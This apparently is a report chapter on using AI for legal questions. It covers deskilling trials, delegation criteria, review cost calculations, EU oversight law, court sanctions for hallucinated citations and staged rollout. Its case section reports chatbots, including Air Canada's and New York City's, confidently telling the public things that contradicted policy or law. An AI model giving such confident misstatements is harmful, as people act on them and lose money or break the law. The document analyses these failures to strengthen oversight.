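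In a randomised trial with about 100 law students, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz (2026) tested what happens when people start with AI and then have to work without it. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose writer commented on a draft of the study, describes the design. The students had 75 minutes to write a memo explaining an unfamiliar rule from five sources, and one group used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Everyone then answered questions and wrote a second memo applying the rule to a client's case, all without AI. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise that memo with Gemini.

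The AI group's first memos were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and the group also did better when it worked on the client's case without AI. At the revision stage, weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. A reviewer who has already written a sound analysis should therefore be wary of asking a model to polish it in a hurry.

In a trial by Anthropic researchers, software developers took a quiz on code they had just written, and those who had worked with AI scored almost two letter grades below those who had not, according to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*. The gap was largest in debugging, the part of programming most like reviewing. In Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026), Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School cites a Cornell study in which students who had used AI on one task did worse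 on later ones and gave up sooner. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that undergraduates who learned a new topic with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than those without it, and the gain was still there a week later.

One possible explanation is that AI helps people who use it to understand something and harms those who use it to finish a task. Reviewing under a quota is closer to finishing a task. None of these trials followed working professionals for the months or years a skill would normally take to fade.

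Until someone runs such a trial, a simple precaution is to have each reviewer answer perhaps one question in ten without AI, before seeing the model's answer. This keeps reviewers reading the law themselves and provides an independent answer to compare with the model's. New staff probably need to answer a much larger share this way, since they have not yet developed the skill.

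## Deciding what to delegate, and who answers for errors

Thoroughly reviewing every answer can take nearly as long as doing the work without a model. An organisation that wants to save time therefore has to delegate, which means letting some answers take effect without a full check. It should decide whether to delegate separately for each class of questions, because the same assistant can be reliable on filing dates and poor on exceptions.

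### Criteria for a class of questions

Six features of a class matter most. The table applies them to two kinds of question from earlier examples.

| Criterion | A law firm looks up the current bankruptcy exemption for a car | An agency decides whether to refuse unemployment benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the rule | One figure in an official notice | Standards such as whether a pay cut was unreasonable |
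| Completeness of the facts | Only the filing date matters | Accounts often leave out a deciding fact |
| Cost and reversibility of an error | The debtor can usually correct the filing before the case closes | The worker may miss rent before anyone corrects it |
| Who bears the error | The firm's client, who can complain to the firm | A claimant who did not choose the tool |
| Chance of discovery | High, since the trustee and creditors check the figure | Low, unless the claimant appeals |
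| Tested error rate | Easy to measure on hundreds of questions | Harder, because experts may disagree about the answer |

A good result on one criterion does not always make up for a bad one on another. A 1% error rate may still be unacceptable if nobody discovers the errors, because the same misreading can affect every similar case for years. Errors are least likely to be discovered when the users are members of the public. Lou and Shin cite figures showing that about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in American state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer.

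Delegating a class of questions also requires a way to recognise which questions belong to it. A rule such as "the assistant may answer questions about deadlines" fails if nobody notices that a particular deadline depends on a disputed classification. It is safer to also list exclusions, such as cases with a foreign element, facts from before the last amendment, or any use of the words "reasonable" or "serious".

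### The expected value of a review

The break-even calculation for checking drafts also works in money instead of time. Review pays for itself when

error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of one review.

In a hypothetical case, an assistant gets 2% of its answers wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each uncaught error costs $5,000. Reviewing an answer saves 0.02 × 0.60 × $5,000 = $60 on average, so a review that costs $40 is worth doing.

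| Situation | Error rate | Catch rate | Loss per error | Benefit of one review | Worth $40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 60% | $5,000 | $60 | Yes |
| Minor consequences | 2% | 60% | $500 | $6 | No |
| Errors that are hard to see, such as omissions | 2% | 30% | $5,000 | $30 | No |
| Questions on a newly amended rule | 6% | 60% | $5,000 | $180 | Yes |

In the third row, a review that catches only 30% of errors brings the total to $110 per answer, including the reviewer's time, compared with an average of $100 for errors without review. That doesn't justify using the answers without review. If a lawyer could answer the question alone for $60 and would be wrong 0.5% of the time, the total would be $85, so the lawyer should do it without the model.

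The error rate is usually the least certain number. If 6 of 300 test answers were wrong, the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 4.3%, and the benefit of a review from about $20 to $130. The average loss can also be misleading. If 99 errors in 100 cost nothing and the other costs $500,000, the average is still $5,000. In that case, the organisation should try to identify the questions that could lead to the expensive error and review all of them.

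Splitting the questions by difficulty often improves the result. Suppose a fifth of the 1,000 questions are hard and have a 6% error rate, while the rest have a 1% rate, so the overall rate is still 2%. Reviewing all the answers brings a net gain of $20,000. Reviewing only the 200 hard ones brings $28,000, because reviewing an easy answer costs $40 and prevents only $30 of losses on average.

### The person wrongly refused

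The cheaper plan leaves about 13 wrong answers per thousand, compared with 8 if someone reviews everything. If these are benefit decisions, about five more people per thousand get the wrong result because checking their cases was not worth the money. The average gain does not justify the error to any of them, because a person who qualifies for a benefit has a legal right to it regardless of how well the system treats other people.

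The agency's accounts can also omit the harm caused by an error. A wrongful refusal may save the agency money while the claimant falls behind on rent, so counting only the agency's costs would lead to too little review of refusals. Including the claimant's loss corrects this, but someone must still estimate the monetary value of harms such as eviction.

Reasons and appeals give the individual a way to correct the result. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge a wrong decision if they do not know why it was made. A useful refusal letter would name the provision, the condition the claimant failed, and the fact the agency relied on. The worker whose pay fell from $35 to $25 an hour could then reply, "I did object, and here is the email." A letter that says only "you do not meet the eligibility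 requirements" gives the worker nothing to correct. The appeal should go to a person who can decide the case afresh, because running the same model again may produce the same misreading.

Appeals catch only the errors that people contest, so they cannot replace review. An agency can reduce the harm further by letting the assistant recommend approvals while a person decides every case that might be refused. A mistaken approval can still do harm, because the agency may later demand repayment from someone who has already spent the money.

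EU law already supports part of this approach. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

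Adding an official who signs whatever the system recommends may not avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A legal recommendation that an official nearly always follows could be treated the same way, though the court has not decided this. The text may also change, because a Digital Omnibus, separate from the amendment to the AI Act, proposes changes to the GDPR. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that this proposal still had to go through the legislative process.

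Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people can ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this right applies if the decision is based on the system and has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover the critical infrastructure systems in Annex III point 2, such as the gas contractor's valve controller. Because the right depends on the high-risk classification, people probably cannot make much use of it until the rules for that classification apply.

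### Human oversight under the AI Act

An assistant that answers legal questions can be a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's application for care benefits. Although the case handler makes the final decision, the chatbot is high-risk because its legal answers materially influence that decision. A chatbot that supplies only facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, is exempt if the case handler has to review the information. A tool that translates the application is also exempt. The assistants that Afane and colleagues tested on Colorado unemployment claims would probably be high-risk if a European agency used them.

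The duties for high-risk systems divide responsibility between the provider and the user. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, the agency or company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when the system plays a part in decisions that affect them.

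"Authority" and "support" are the hardest requirements in that list to meet. An official who needs a manager's permission to depart from the recommendation lacks authority. One who has four minutes per file, like the Los Angeles court attorneys, may know the law well but lack the time to apply it.

For a benefits chatbot, these duties start on 2 December 2027. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, a system already in use by that date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A benefits office that introduces its chatbot in November 2027 could therefore have nearly three years before the oversight duties apply.

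The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the AI Act already applies to ordinary chatbots. It used to require organisations "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since July, they have had to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee any particular level. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new texts. The amendment's preamble gives the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.

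*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that organisations do not need certificates, standard courses or an AI officer. But it recommends keeping records of training, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it causes harm. For a firm that uses a chatbot to interpret regulations, a short session on omitted exceptions and outdated text would be more useful than a general course on the history of AI.

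### Lawyers and the courts

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, even if a colleague or an AI tool wrote it. The American Bar Association applied this principle to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. It advises lawyers to understand the abilities and limits of the tools they use, protect clients' confidential information, and supervise colleagues who use AI. The amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. The opinion interprets model rules and does not bind state courts, but judges apply similar duties. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), a federal court in Oregon treated knowledge of the technology's risks as part of a lawyer's duty of competence and recommended checking every citation in a reliable service.

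The English High Court took the same position in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), which it heard together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless man. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on his own client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also held that written guidance alone was not enough, and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure lawyers follow it.

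American penalties in 2026 ranged from a warning to the loss of the case. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark dispute, one defence brief contained 13 invented citations and eight real cases with invented quotations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. The lawyer then filed more false citations while explaining the first ones. In February the judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, according to The National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026). In October she also ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. His client suffered the heaviest consequence, losing the chance to defend the claim.

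A federal appeals court fined each lawyer in *Whiting* $15,000 and made them pay their opponents' fees and double costs, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. In Oregon, a federal judge imposed $110,000 in fines and fees on two lawyers and called their case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", according to the ABA Journal. Most penalties are much smaller. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI sanction wave* (2026) counted at least $145,000 in American sanctions in the first quarter of 2026, and the *Whiting* fines and the Oregon penalty made up about 96% of that.

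Lawyers are responsible for errors in their filings even when they use an expensive product. In Pennsylvania, a lawyer had to pay $4,000 after one of the best-known legal research tools produced eight false citations, according to Law360's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026). Honesty about errors can still help a lawyer avoid a fine. In November, a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

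Language models can invent testimony as well as citations. Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in New Mexico, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of a murder trial and expected "a bulletproof summary". His appeal brief then included testimony from witnesses who did not exist. In September 2026 the state's highest court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A public defender has taken over the appeal of his client, who is serving a life sentence.

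These penalties have not stopped the problem. *Federal judge imposes what may be the most expensive sanction for hallucinations* (2026), a law blog post from April, reports that one running count of cases had risen from 768 to 901 in about a month. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports seven such decisions in Canada in 2024, 87 in 2025 and 74 in the first half of 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 81% of these decisions, and professional discipline cannot reach most of them. Discipline also mainly catches errors that an opponent can prove by looking up a citation. A lawyer who cites the right article but misses its exception is more likely to lose the argument than to pay a fine, so the number of sanctions is a poor measure of how common confident misreadings are.

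### When the public relied on the answer

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot confidently told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, which the chatbot linked to in its answer, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and the airline refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind courts, and different terms of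 use might have changed the result, but it shows that a company can be held responsible for wrong answers its model gives customers.

New York City's chatbot for business owners misstated the law on a larger scale. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, and shops they could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings, and in January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut it down. No business appears to have said publicly that it broke the law on the chatbot's advice, but this is weak evidence that none did, since an employer who took tips may never have learned that this was illegal.

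Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the system it uses to penalise jobseekers. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a law academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the recommendations still stood. That may be true, but readers could no longer treat the report's references as evidence for them.

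A company that breaks a regulation because its AI assistant misread the text is in a worse position than Moffatt. It is still liable to the regulator, and its contract with the software vendor will often limit what it can recover. Records of careful checking do not remove the duty to comply, but they may reduce a fine under the AI Act, since authorities consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent.

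San Francisco successfully used STARA to list its commissions, according to researchers who built the tool. Officials could compare the results with the bodies they already knew of, and a lawyer could open the cited provision for each new one. The task was low-risk because any body the tool missed would have stayed off a list that was already incomplete. The chatbots in New York and at Air Canada, by contrast, answered people who could not check the answers and were likely to act on them at once.

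### Delegating in stages

An organisation can start with a harmless stage and extend the model's role only if the results justify it. The plan below is for an invented agency that receives 1,000 questions a month about one licensing scheme.

| Stage | What the assistant does | Who checks | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Answers the same questions as staff, who do not see its answers | Two experts compare the answers | Its serious errors are no more frequent than the staff's |
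| Full review | Drafts answers for one class of questions | A person checks every draft against the law | Reviewers rarely change the substance, and seeded errors show that they are paying attention |
| Sampled review | Sends routine answers directly | A person checks 100 random answers a month, and every answer that refuses something | The agency may add another class, starting again at the first stage |

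Parallel running also measures the staff's own error rate. Without that comparison, the agency might reject an assistant that is better than its current service. The agency should keep the assistant's scope narrow, and the assistant should pass questions outside it to a person without attempting an answer.

Each answer needs a log entry that would let someone reconstruct it. The entry should contain the question, the facts supplied and their date, the provisions given to the model with their version dates, the model's version and settings, the answer, the name of any reviewer, and the reason if the reviewer overrode the answer. The law firm DLA Piper recommends analysing overrides and using patterns of disagreement to improve the system. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, because a licence holder might not discover an error until an inspection two years later.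 Data protection law limits how long the agency can keep personal details, so the agency may have to store the legal sources separately from the names.

These logs are especially useful after the law changes. When the European Commission publishes its final guidelines on high-risk systems, a company with good records can find every past answer that relied on the draft and check whether the conclusion still holds, without rereading every final letter. Companies should retest after an amendment, a new model, a different search system, a new document collection or a change in the kinds of questions people ask. Until the retest is complete, the affected questions should go back to full review.

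The agency should write down its conditions for withdrawal before the assistant goes live, since stopping a popular tool is harder later. Suppose the accepted error rate is 2%. The agency could suspend sampled review if a monthly sample of 100 contains six or more errors. If the rate were still 2%, that would happen in only about 1.5% of months. If the rate had risen to 8%, the rule would trigger in about four out of five months. If it had only doubled to 4%, the rule would trigger in about one out of five months, so the agency should also look at total errors over several months.

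A single error that is serious and likely to recur can justify suspending some of the assistant's answers. If the assistant wrongly tells one applicant that an exception no longer exists, the agency should immediately stop it from answering that type of question, search the logs for similar answers and contact the people affected. One named person should have the authority to do this without waiting for a committee. The agency also needs enough trained staff to answer the questions by hand while the assistant is off. Otherwise it will be under pressure to switch the assistant back on before anyone has found the cause.
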